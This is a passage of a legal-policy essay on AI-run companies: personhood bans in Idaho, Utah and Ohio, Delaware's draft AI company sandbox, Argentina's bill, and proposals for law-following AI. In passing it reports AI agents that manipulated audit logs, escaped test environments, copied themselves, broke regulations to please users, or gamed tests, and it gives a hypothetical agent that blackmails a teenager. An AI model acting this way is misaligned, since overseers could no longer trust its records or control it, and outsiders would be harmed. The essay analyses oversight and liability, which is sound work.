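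Jung (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations* that no jurisdiction recognises electronic personhood. Liebman mentions one possible exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but the government never released any documents to prove it.

### What a ban on AI persons stops

If the vending-machine program operates in Idaho without a company, it can't own the machines or sue a supplier in its own name. This was already true before 2022, because the law treated programs as property. The statute mainly stops Idaho judges from deciding in the future that a sufficiently capable program should be allowed to bring its own lawsuit. Utah's version also stops city councils from allowing this by ordinance. Both statutes would block the direct rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, unless the legislature changed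 the law.

Suppose the founder puts the program in charge of an LLC. The LLC signs the lease, owns the machines and answers the lawsuit, while the program only makes the LLC's decisions. Bayern uses a company because software isn't a legal person, so his technique doesn't depend on treating it as one.

Utah's definition of legal personhood refers to legal rights and obligations, and a program that controls an LLC through its operating agreement acquires neither. If the rent is late, for example, the landlord sues the LLC. An opponent could argue that a Utah court "recognizes" the program's personhood by enforcing the agreement, but that argument would have to overcome the definition.

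The Idaho debates would not help the opponent much. Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols how she could justify granting personhood to corporations but denying it to other nonhumans. Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with corporate personhood. A judge who consulted that exchange would conclude that the legislature meant to leave companies alone.

Idaho's ban on AI personhood exempts any "legal or business entity recognized by the laws of the state" before July 2022. A court would almost certainly read this as covering kinds of entity, including the LLC, which Idaho recognised long before 2022. If the exception covered only individual companies, somebody might claim that an LLC formed in 2023 is an inanimate object and therefore not a person. But the same reasoning would abolish every Idaho company formed since the cut-off date, including those run entirely by humans.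 Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, recommends that Idaho repeal the ban because she sees tension between it and the corporate personhood of businesses operated through AI.

### The Ohio bill and two companies that own each other

Ohio's bill is a more serious obstacle because it also covers property and company office. Suppose two Ohio LLCs, A and B, own each other, and their founder has withdrawn, leaving the vending program in control of both.

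The denial of personhood doesn't affect A and B, because the bill's definition of "person" excludes AI systems but includes any entity that Ohio law recognises as a person, as it does both of them. An opponent might reply that a company and its program together form a "system" that simulates human thought, which makes the company itself an AI system. But this reading would apply to any business that had automated enough of its decisions, and the bill doesn't specify how much is enough.

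The ban on AI holding company office is more promising. An AI system may not be "designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role". The founder has not appointed any program to a position, since each company's only member is the other company. But the program does everything a manager would do, and a judge could reasonably hold that it serves in a "similar role".

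The bill makes the appointment void, but it does not dissolve the company, appoint a new manager or settle whether leases the program has already signed are valid, so it is hard to know what would happen next. B would have to find a human to run A, but B can act only through A. The vending machines would probably keep operating unless a creditor or a state official asked a court to step in.

The property rules also leave ownership with the two companies. A program can't hold title to the machines, but A does. The bill denies that AI systems are legal entities capable of controlling property, but no one in this example claims that the program is one. Assets that the program manages belong to the person responsible for operating it, and that person can be A or B.

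Claggett also wanted a human to be liable, and the table lists Ohio as making owners and users responsible. But the bill defines an "owner" as any human, corporation or other recognised entity that "creates, controls, deploys, operates" the system, so A and B both qualify. Customers who got sick could sue A, as they could without the bill, but could collect no more than the two companies had. Owners must also maintain "proper oversight", but the bill doesn't require the overseer to be human, so B could claim to supervise A by running another copy of the program.

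The founder is a better target, since anyone who creates or deploys a program also counts as its owner. But the bill defines owners in the present tense, so a founder who left ten years ago will argue that the definition no longer covers him. If the bill made founders responsible for as long as the program ran, many would keep some power to stop it. Clarifying how long founders stay responsible would do more to prevent algorithmic entities than the declaration about sentience.

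The bill also lets a victim pierce the corporate veil and pursue a parent company or controlling entity by showing, for example, that somebody deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. This doesn't help in the present case, because A and B are each other's parent. It could help the victims of an AI-run company with a rich owner, if they could prove what the owner intended. But a parent is liable for violations of the bill only if the victim proves one of three listed grounds. Mixing the company's money with the owner's isn't one of them, so an owner who did that might escape liability.

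The bar on AI managers would most clearly affect less dangerous companies. The A-corp and Brensing's pair of companies both openly put an AI in charge under a human who can intervene, and in Ohio the appointment would be void. An honest owner could instead name himself manager and follow the program's advice, which would at least give investigators a human to question. A and B would have no human in any office, and whether the bill applied to them would depend on how a judge interpreted "similar role".

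A legislature could close the gap by requiring every chain of owners or managers to end with a human who has the power to overrule the software. But the founder might still charter the companies in another state.

### Human directors and hired nominees

Many countries already require a human in the boardroom. Britain requires at least one human director, but Jung notes that Germany, Switzerland and Hungary allow only humans on a board. France lets one company sit on another's board, but the company must name a permanent human representative, who has the same duties and liabilities as a director. Jung says a robot's appointment would be void under all of these laws. A venture capital firm in Hong Kong announced in 2014 that a program called Vital had joined its board, but Vital was legally only an observer.

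A British-style rule deals with A and B better than the Ohio bill because it requires a human director, so no one has to prove that a program is a manager. If A had no human director, an official could see the violation from the register without reading the operating agreement or examining any software. To work, the rule has to cover every kind of company, but Britain's does not apply to limited liability partnerships.

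German and Swiss law also limit what human directors may delegate to AI. A board can use AI for analysis and some daily tasks, but Jung argues that the directors must set the strategy, organise the company and monitor it themselves. On this view, a director who only signs what the program produces is breaking the law.

Nominee directors routinely break this rule. The two in LoPucki's example each served more than 4,000 companies and could not have read every lease. If A hired a nominee director, its papers would look normal while the program kept making the decisions.

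Under British law, a court can disqualify an unfit director for up to 15 years. The law also recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors usually follow. A program is not a person, so this rule could apply at most to the company through which the program gave its instructions.

Some countries limit how many companies one person can direct. India's limit is 20, so anyone supplying directors for 4,000 companies would need at least 200 people, any of whom might talk to the police. The limit is less useful against a single program that needs ten companies, because one nominee could direct them all.

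A nominee still gives the state a human to question and, if necessary, imprison. Heavier penalties would raise nominees' fees and drive some of them out of business. But the usual contract lets the client dismiss the nominee at any time, so a nominee who objected to the contaminated sandwiches could be dismissed the same day. The law could give the human director sole power to suspend the program, and it could delay any dismissal until another human had taken over. The director could then stop the sales if he was monitoring the business closely enough to know about them.

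## Proposals to admit AI-run companies on conditions

Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI manager. A draft law in Delaware would instead create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which must have an AI manager and meet conditions on the owner's money, the AI's records and the firms it may deal with. Argentina's government has proposed going further by making human shareholders optional.

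### Wyoming's precedent

In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that lets a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, register as an LLC. A DAO is a group that pools money and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, usually by letting holders of digital tokens vote. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* lists Wyoming's law among several arrangements that let an algorithm control a company but "still assume a human is somewhere in the chain".

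As first passed, the statute allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed" only if its programs could still be changed, and it required a DAO that took no action for a year to be dissolved. These rules suit a group of people who vote on business decisions, such as where to put their vending machines, and occasionally correct the software, rather than a founder who wants a program that nobody can alter. The law is therefore more of a precedent for AI-run companies than for algorithmic entities.

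### How Delaware's draft came about

In June 2025, Delaware's legislature directed the state's AI Commission and Secretary of State to work on the idea by designing a regulatory sandbox, a temporary scheme in which approved firms try something new under special rules and supervision (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). State Senator Stephanie Hansen told Delaware News that it would put Delaware "ahead of other states".

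A subcommittee led by the technology entrepreneur Patrick Callahan set out to write legislation based on the ideas of a separate group formed by Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted the bill. The text dates from June 2, 2026.

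Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan in Fortune that July with John Nay. Nay's company, Norm Ai, sells AI legal services and leads a partnership with the state to develop the framework. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI agents will move offshore if no American state offers them a legal form that keeps them accountable.

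Lawmakers return in January 2027. In late October, Representative Krista Griffith, a subcommittee member, said that the full commission still had questions and had not yet sent the draft to the legislature (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax.

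The sandbox would open within six months of the bill's enactment and last 30 months. Each test could run for up to 24 months or until the sandbox closed, whichever came first, so a company that registered in the tenth month would have at most 20 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

These dates leave little time to learn from the results. The committee that runs the sandbox must publish its final report within six months of the last test. If the sandbox opened as late as the draft allows and a test ran to the end, the Act could expire six months before the report was due. Legislators would then have to decide on an extension without the report.

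### The owner and the AI manager

Under the draft from the Delaware House of Representatives, an AIC has exactly one member and an AI agent as its manager. The member chooses the agent, can change its abilities and training, can read every record and can dissolve the company at any time. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the company as suing at the agent's direction.

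The AIC is therefore an AI-run company with an owner, much like the A-corp, so objections to ownerless entities apply to it only partly. The member can stop an agent that buys contaminated food, and stands to lose money if the business goes wrong. But the member might never check what the agent is doing. The draft gives the member a duty of care towards the AIC but no specific duty to supervise the agent to protect outsiders.

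Bayern's methods of removing the owner would mostly fail for an AIC. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change this, though it can change the 90-day rule in the uniform LLC act. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC, so two of them can't own each other.

However, the member doesn't have to be human, and in the sandbox it can't be, because only organisations formed in Delaware may apply. A founder could set up two ordinary LLCs that own each other and make one of them the member of an AIC. The application must name a human contact and disclose any criminal convictions of key staff, so the committee might well notice that no human owned the company. But the draft doesn't require any of these people to have power over the agent. If the legislature later made the form permanent and abolished the committee, nobody would be left to spot such an arrangement.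 A rule that every chain of owners must end with a human would prevent it.

A member is normally not liable for an AIC's debts. The main exceptions are:

- **Too little capital.** The member owes the AIC whatever it needs to be "adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce this debt. A court may also treat an underfunded AIC as the member's agent or instrument.
- **Fraud or wilful lawbreaking.** The member is liable for using the AIC for either. The draft defines a wilful violation to include one where the person *should have known* that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.
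- **Business outside the stated purpose.** The member is liable for causing or allowing business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose in the AIC's founding document.
- **The member's own conduct.** Being a member doesn't protect anyone from liability under other laws for what they did themselves.

The table matches the draft's conditions to the dangers they address.

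| Condition | Danger it addresses | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One member, who can replace the agent or close the company | Nobody can stop the software | The member can be a company and may pay no attention |
| Minimum capital and a duty to top it up | The company can't pay for the harm it causes | There is no figure yet, and a poor member can't top it up |
| A signed record of every action | Nobody can find out what the software did | The agent writes the record |
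| A stated purpose | The agent moves into riskier business | The member can amend the purpose |
| Disclosure before any transaction | Customers don't know the terms or whom to complain to | People outside the transaction learn nothing |
| Trade only with organisations | Consumers buy from a company they can't assess | An organisation may resell to consumers |
| No banking | Depositors lose their savings | Other kinds of finance remain open |
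| Suspension by officials | Harm continues while a court considers the case | Officials must learn of the harm, and the off switch must work |
| Expiry after 36 months | A mistake becomes permanent | Companies in the scheme will have reason to lobby for an extension |

### What the capital rule would have to achieve

The draft has a five-part test for adequate capital. The AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the business it does, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or short-term securities. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

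In the earlier sandwich example, laboratory tests cost $200,000 a year and cut the annual probability of an outbreak by 0.8 percentage points. The owner had a financial reason to pay for them only if he stood to lose at least $25 million in an outbreak ($200,000 ÷ 0.008). A capital rule would have to put that much at risk to get this business to test its sandwiches without relying on insurance or regulation.

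The same division gives a much lower figure for a safer business. Suppose an AIC translates contracts, and checks costing $2,000 a year would cut the probability of an expensive mistake by five percentage points. The company would need only $40,000 at stake to have a reason to pay for them. A single minimum for both companies would either exclude the translator or leave the sandwich company with no reason to test. The draft should specify whether the minimum can vary by business, which it currently leaves open.

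Even a well-chosen minimum would be an expensive way to make the sandwich company careful. Its owner would have to keep $25 million in cash or short-term securities to run a business that earns $150,000 a year before spending on safety. Insurance would be more practical, since $50 million of cover would cost about $100,000 a year with the tests, excluding the insurer's own costs. Under the draft, an AIC may buy insurance but doesn't have to, and a policy wouldn't count towards the cash minimum.

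The duty to top up the capital might matter more than the minimum. Suppose the AIC holds $1 million, its member is an LLC with another $5 million, and the human behind the LLC keeps $25 million elsewhere. An outbreak then causes $50 million of harm, leaving the AIC with debts far above its assets. On a literal reading, the member must pay the difference into the AIC, and the victims can enforce this as creditors. That would raise the amount at stake from $1 million to $6 million. The tests would then save the owner $48,000 a year, still less than a quarter of their cost.

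The member's lawyers would dispute this reading, because another clause protects members from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". If the duty covered every debt, an AIC would hardly have limited liability. But victims would lose the duty's protection when they most needed it if it ended once the AIC was insolvent. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that officials are trying to define "where exactly liability lands", but the draft leaves this unclear when an AIC is insolvent.

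The victims could also argue that $1 million was never enough capital for a business that could do $50 million of harm. But a judge might accept the Secretary's minimum as sufficient, much as New York's highest court accepted the legal minimum of insurance in the taxi case.

### Records and built-in limits

The agent must document every action in a signed record. The member must keep the company's records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and officials can inspect them on request. Investigators could in principle learn far more about an AIC than about an ordinary company, which has no comparable duty to write down each decision.

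However, the agent keeps the record of its own behaviour. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of the proposal, mentions reports of AI agents that ignored instructions and manipulated audit logs. It raises the question of how officials could verify compliance from evidence the agent may have influenced. The legislature could reduce this risk by requiring a separate system to keep a record that the agent could not edit. Officials could also compare that record with those of the AIC's bank and suppliers.

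Somebody also has to read the log. Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would do this, but the June draft doesn't require it. If an agent took 5,000 actions a day, an attorney who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 14 hours to review one day's work. A log would therefore be more useful for explaining an accident than for preventing one, unless software flagged the actions that needed review.

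Fasken also describes guardrails that an AIC must encode in its software before it starts work. The agent would check each planned action against these limits, so a program with permission to buy snacks would not sign a lease. These checks might prevent harm instead of just recording it, but the June draft does not include them either. Under the draft, the AIC has a stated purpose, and the applicant must swear that it can shut the agent down.

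Norm Ai's executives favour restraining agents through their design, their tools and AI supervisors. In a background paper described in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, they acknowledge that an agent's behaviour "may not be fully predictable". It would be sensible to write these limits into law and require someone other than the operator to test them.

### Knowledge and intent

For claims that depend on a state of mind, the draft would have courts presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent possesses or can derive from its training. Courts would also presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences.

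Suppose the agent falsely tells a catering firm that a laboratory tests every batch of sandwiches. The firm could sue the AIC for fraud without finding a human who knew the statement was false. This improves on the usual position, in which the absence of a human manager could defeat the suit.

The presumption of knowledge may be too broad. A language model learns from so much text that a court might presume the company knew about an obscure safety notice that every competitor had missed. The presumption of intent might let an insurer refuse payment under the usual exclusion for intended harm. Both presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC, not to the member, so they make it easier to win a case but do not increase the money available to pay damages.

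### Customers and outsiders

Before each transaction, the AIC must give the other party the member's name and contact details, the test's expected end date and the contacts for complaints. It must also explain that Delaware doesn't endorse the test and that the company has a liability shield. The required disclosures don't expressly include the fact that an AI is in charge, but the company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it.

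Disclosure helps a firm that can act on it. A landlord who learned about the shield could ask the member for a guarantee or a larger deposit. The landlord would also have to accept that any dispute goes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which could be inconvenient for a small business in another state.

The draft defines the other party to a transaction as an organisation, which excludes individuals. The vending company could not use the sandbox to sell sandwiches to passers-by, but it might sell them to a catering firm that supplied offices. Office workers who fell ill would have received no warning, but they could usually sue the caterer, and a caterer that knew this would have a reason to ask for laboratory reports. The restriction puts a business that can protect itself between the AIC and the public, which may protect consumers better than any disclosure.

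It wouldn't help a victim with no connection to the transaction, such as a hospital whose computers the agent damaged while looking for cheaper suppliers. The hospital could sue the AIC, but its compensation would depend on the AIC's capital.

The ban on banking leaves other financial activities open. The draft doesn't forbid an AIC to trade shares or cryptocurrency, and members of Delaware's subcommittee have named financial technology as one of the fields they want to admit. A fast and badly supervised program could do the most financial damage to outsiders in these activities.

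### The critics' case

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the AIC "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Nay's own work supports the first complaint. He argued in a 2023 essay in *Science*, as he and Patibanda-Sanchez recall, that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run solely by an AI agent. If he is right, a founder can already set up such a company as an ordinary LLC, without minimum capital, a log or a committee's permission.

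The draft leaves that option open. Its conditions bind only operators who volunteer, and an operator who wanted to avoid supervision would not apply. This weakens the argument that the AIC would bring AI agents under control. The AIC would be useful mainly for what legislators learned from cooperative firms.

Those firms would want legal certainty in return. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that Delaware might be trying to provide such certainty, but that the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield". The owner of an AI-run LLC can't be sure whether a court would treat the program as the owner's agent and hold the owner liable for what it did. An AIC with adequate capital would remove much of that uncertainty in the owner's favour.

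Baker's criticism needs some qualification, because the shield is in other respects weaker than an ordinary LLC's. A member must top up the capital, and can be liable for lawbreaking that the member should have recognised but did not. Whether the shield is too generous therefore depends largely on the minimum capital. A minimum of $25 million would make the shield expensive for a careful sandwich company, but at $1 million the shield would protect a careless one.

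Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, sees "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm AICs might cause. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the sandbox, but notes that nobody knows which businesses they would admit.

The draft justifies his concern. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the state's chief justice, would decide on applications, normally within 30 days. It would have to consider whether the applicant understands the technology and can protect the other parties if the test fails, but the draft excludes no line of business except banking. The committee could also exempt an applicant from state regulations and licences if the responsible agency agreed, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law.

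Supporters can point out that the Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Creditors and the attorney general could also ask a court to dissolve it. These powers would partly solve a problem with ownerless LLCs, where outsiders may have nobody to act for them.

The Secretary of State would have a conflict of interest, however, as the official who would promote the scheme, chair the committee, set the minimum capital and police the companies. According to Fasken, company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and the Secretary has indicated that income from AICs is part of the reason for the proposal. The sandbox itself would raise little, since even 1,000 AICs paying the $1,000 annual tax would bring in only $1 million a year. The state would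 earn more if the form became permanent and popular, so the Secretary would have a financial reason to favour that outcome. An independent body could set the minimum capital and judge the results instead.

Hansen told WHYY that incidents reported in 2026 of AI agents escaping their test environments gave her "a lot of pause". Callahan answered that those agents had escaped technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware proposes a legal sandbox. He likened the two to a firewall and a fire code.

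The legal sandbox relies partly on the technical one, although he is right that the two share only a name. Officials can revoke an AIC's permission in an afternoon, but this stops the harm only if the operator can then stop the agent. An agent that had copied itself to another company's computers might keep working.

Representative Frank Burns thinks protecting owners will "encourage riskier models". Shavell's analysis is good reason to expect this if the capital rule is weak.

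### The congressional inquiry

On October 26, 2026, Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the state's plan could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts. He gave Meyer until November 9 to provide documents dating back to January 2025, including conversations with consultants and the administration's "internal AI chat logs".

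Comer also complained of secrecy and "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself and keep out competitors. The state had declined to answer WHYY's questions about its relationship with Norm Ai. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, and Griffith said her subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State, but the company could gain far more if its products became the usual way to comply with the new law.

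The draft does little to address this fear, because a rejected competitor could not appeal against the committee's decision and the applications would be confidential. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, and firms could still protect their trade secrets.

Meyer's first public answer was dismissive. Five days before the midterm elections, he questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to Delaware's governor and said his administration would wait for "the political winds" to die down. No formal reply appears to be public. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of the House on January 3, 2027, so Comer will no longer be able to pursue the matter as chair.

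His successor may not drop it. Burns, a Democrat, shares some of Comer's concerns and said that worries about AI were not partisan. He also warned that Delaware could lose its position as the home of American companies if Congress took over company law. A federal rule on AI-run companies would be harder to avoid than a state one.

### Argentina's proposal

In a Financial Times column in early June 2026, President Javier Milei invited AI to Argentina. RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026) reports that he compared his "non-human corporations" to the Dutch East India Company of 1602 and hoped that Buenos Aires would be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail. Stevens (2026), in *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?*, quotes him as saying that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". The other parts of his plan were low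 taxes and a commitment to leave AI unregulated, according to A24's *En una columna del Financial Times, Javier Milei defendió el desarrollo*.

The new forms are part of a bill to replace the country's company law, which dates to 1972, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Pessarini describes two of the forms. An "automated company" needs no employees for its ordinary operations, and a DAO follows a protocol, a set of technical rules that AI agents might have written. Perfil's *Las sociedades IA no deben tener identidad jurídica*, an opinion piece against the bill, quotes a clause under which a company is not a DAO if it uses technology only for administration. For example, a vending company that used a program only to reorder snacks would remain an ordinary company.

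Accounts differ on who would be responsible for the company's debts. Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros* reports that under article 14 the entity pays for harm from its own assets, but objects that the provision doesn't settle who controls those assets or who faces prosecution. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill allows a company without shareholders but still requires a human to be responsible for its debts. Pessarini writes that victims could pursue the personal wealth of the businesspeople behind the company if the harm was intentional.

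If liability requires intention, it would rarely help people who ate the untested sandwiches, because a program may have cancelled the tests without any human deciding to. Making a human liable for all the company's debts would protect people much better, and would go beyond anything Delaware clearly requires of a member. But one person's savings would seldom cover $50 million of harm, so the company would still need insurance.

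The bill is based on a paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the head of the satellite company Satellogic. The paper proposed supervisory bodies, insurance, an off switch and a committee of humans who would share liability for an AI-run company's debts. Critics told Pessarini that the bill doesn't specify these safeguards. Kargieman's committee members would have had a reason to watch the software and a means of stopping it, even in a company without shareholders.

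The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei that companies run by AI could own assets, hire people and sue. He said legal status would give AIs access to the financial, economic and political systems, a concern similar to LoPucki's. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports that Milei answered that a legal framework would make such companies easier to regulate, and that legal personhood for AI agents "does not mean launching the Judgment Day of Terminator".

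Registration can make a company easier to find and sue, as Arbel and colleagues argue in the case of the A-corp. But Milei's answer fits badly with his promise to leave AI unregulated, since a government gains little from finding a company that has no rules to obey. The objections to ownerless entities also apply more directly to Argentina's bill than to Delaware's draft. If the bill allows companies without shareholders, founders would not need LLCs that own each other to keep a human from taking the profits or replacing the software. The bill was still in committee in Argentina's Congress in late September 2026.

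## Controls on the AI system and its operators instead of the company

Delaware's draft and Argentina's bill both attach their conditions to a company, so neither applies to a program that never registers one. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which a gang's AI agent joins a chat server for cryptocurrency investors, blackmails a teenager who has boasted of his gains, and sends $90,000 of his money to the gang. Company law would not affect this agent. LoPucki put direct regulation of AI first on his list of reforms but left the details to others. The main proposals since then would regulate how developers design AI agents, make somebody liable for what the agents do, or require people to register them.

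### Legal duties without legal rights

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves, and to require the people who build and use these agents to make sure the agents obey. A "law-following" agent would serve its user loyally but refuse unlawful instructions. The proposal doesn't require AI to become a legal person, because duties and rights can exist separately. An AI agent could have duties without any rights, much as a small child has many rights and few duties.

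They contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user. A henchman still obeys a law if breaking it would probably do its user more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

In the vending company's food recall, a henchman would obey the recall while one company held all the assets, but would sell the food once it had divided the assets among ten companies. A law-following manager would withdraw the food in both cases, even if the owner ordered it not to.

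Under company law, states grant charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duty to it. If a program takes over a director's work without taking on that duty, the company loses a safeguard. The loss is greatest in an algorithmic entity, because it has no human left who could refuse to break the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues are more cautious about business than this example suggests, and have not decided when private companies should face the same requirement as government. Their main concern is government, where software might carry out an illegal order that a human official would have refused. They would focus on constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic injury law, and would let an AI agent take some legal risks.

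An AI manager that follows the law could also exploit gaps in it. Dividing a business among ten companies is usually legal, and removing the last human owner is legal too if Bayern is right. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find tricks that no human ever noticed. The content of company law therefore matters more when the software running a company obeys it.

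### Training and testing a law-following manager

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can read statutes in ordinary English, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Programmers would therefore not have to translate each law into code, which earlier scholars often assumed would be necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI already tell their models to avoid illegal acts, in the documents that set out how the models should behave.

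Experiments in 2026 suggest that giving an AI agent a rule does not ensure that it obeys. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as company purchasing agents. Each model's instructions included an environmental regulation on large purchases, but suppliers certified under it cost nearly twice as much as the others. Agents broke the regulation to give users what they wanted. Stating the penalty could make violations more likely, because agents then treated the legal duty as a calculation, which favoured breaking the law.

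*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that AI agents and people used copyrighted material improperly at similar rates under neutral instructions. When researchers told both to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted material.

These results are evidence against relying on fines or written instructions alone. They don't show that AI systems can't be designed to follow the law, since nobody had trained these models to meet a legal standard of obedience.

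O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to reach a minimum score in an official test before anyone may deploy it for high-stakes uses. An examiner could give the vending program a series of simulated food recalls, varying the profit, the penalty, the chance of detection and the owner's orders. A law-following agent would withdraw the food every time, whereas a henchman would sell it when the expected profit exceeded the expected penalty.

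The test would be less informative if the agent could tell it was being tested. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose, and that nobody knows how to build an agent that treats the law as binding instead of merely complying. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that present training methods can't guarantee obedience. Salib and Goldstein worry about systems whose training has already failed, so the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues is of limited use against them. A design rule may prevent some of those systems from being built, but it gives people no way to control one that already exists.

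A founder could also retrain an open model to ignore the law. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues consider penalties for possessing or using such an agent, and chips that would run only certified agents. Chip controls might stop a founder whom no company registrar would notice. They would also give the certificate issuers great power over honest users, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that badly designed approval rules could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

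### Agency law and its limits

Agency law governs people who act for others. An agent's authorised contracts bind the principal, the person who gives the instructions. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although another service costs $75. The employer probably has to pay, because an assistant could reasonably think the instruction covered the expense.

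Some scholars would apply similar rules to AI. If an owner told the vending program to keep the machines full, a sensible order of snacks would bind the owner, but the purchase of ten delivery vans might not. Several have also proposed making users pay for harm their AI agents cause, as employers often must for their employees. This would build on rules courts already know and make somebody with money responsible.

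Desai and Riedl think software agents aren't comparable to human agents. An agency relationship needs the consent of both sides, and software can't consent. The law also disciplines human agents through their fear of losing money or going to prison, which software lacks. A van dealer could normally sue a human agent who bought ten vans without authority, but could recover nothing from a program, so either the program's owner pays or the dealer bears the loss.

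They also warn that treating software like a human agent could lead to legal personhood for software and shield the businesses behind it from liability. Air Canada tried to use its chatbot this way, and a developer might similarly argue that its agent had exceeded its authority and should take the blame. This risk is a good reason not to put duties on software alone. O'Keefe and colleagues largely address it by giving developers and users a duty of their own. But an owner might still cite the agent's test certificate as proof of care, so a legislature should specify that passing the test is no defence to a claim for compensation.

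Courts can also apply agency law to the businesses behind the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of AI for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was a company that could pay damages, so the court didn't have to treat a program as a person.

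Desai and Riedl would rather control AI agents through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to interact. A wholesaler could set its ordering system to reject any purchase above $500 unless a human confirmed it. The limit would work equally well against an ownerless company and a program with no company. However, the wholesaler has to want a limit, and the limit does little against a program that breaks in, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

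### Making the deployer or developer pay

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for autonomous agents' actions. Courts were adapting ordinary contract, product liability and negligence law, with inconsistent results. One proposed reform is strict liability for the deployer, the person or company that puts an agent to work. Under this rule, customers who ate the untested sandwiches would not have to prove that the owner was careless or that the program intended anything.

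The effect of strict liability depends on who counts as the deployer. If only the sandwich company counts, limited liability still leaves the owner with no financial reason to pay for the laboratory tests. If the owner who set the program running also counts, the rule works like unlimited liability and the tests become worth paying for. A rule on deployers therefore needs to define when the human behind a company counts as a deployer.

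The company that developed the AI model usually has more money than the AI system or its operators. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as the system learns after deployment. A court can presume a defect if the producer withholds technical evidence the court has ordered it to provide.

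This helps people injured by faulty software, but customers might struggle to prove that a program that cancels food tests to raise profits is defective, because it may be doing what the owner asked. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing a separate proposal on AI liability, and the EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act mainly requires those who deploy high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, and does not make them prepare for new kinds of malicious use.

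Developers also know little about their customers' businesses. If an AI developer had to pay for every contaminated sandwich its customers sold, it might ban food companies from using its model or charge them all more, including the careful ones. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a narrower duty focused on what developers control. Developers would have to build agents that ask for confirmation at suitable points and keep records showing when an agent went beyond what its user had delegated.

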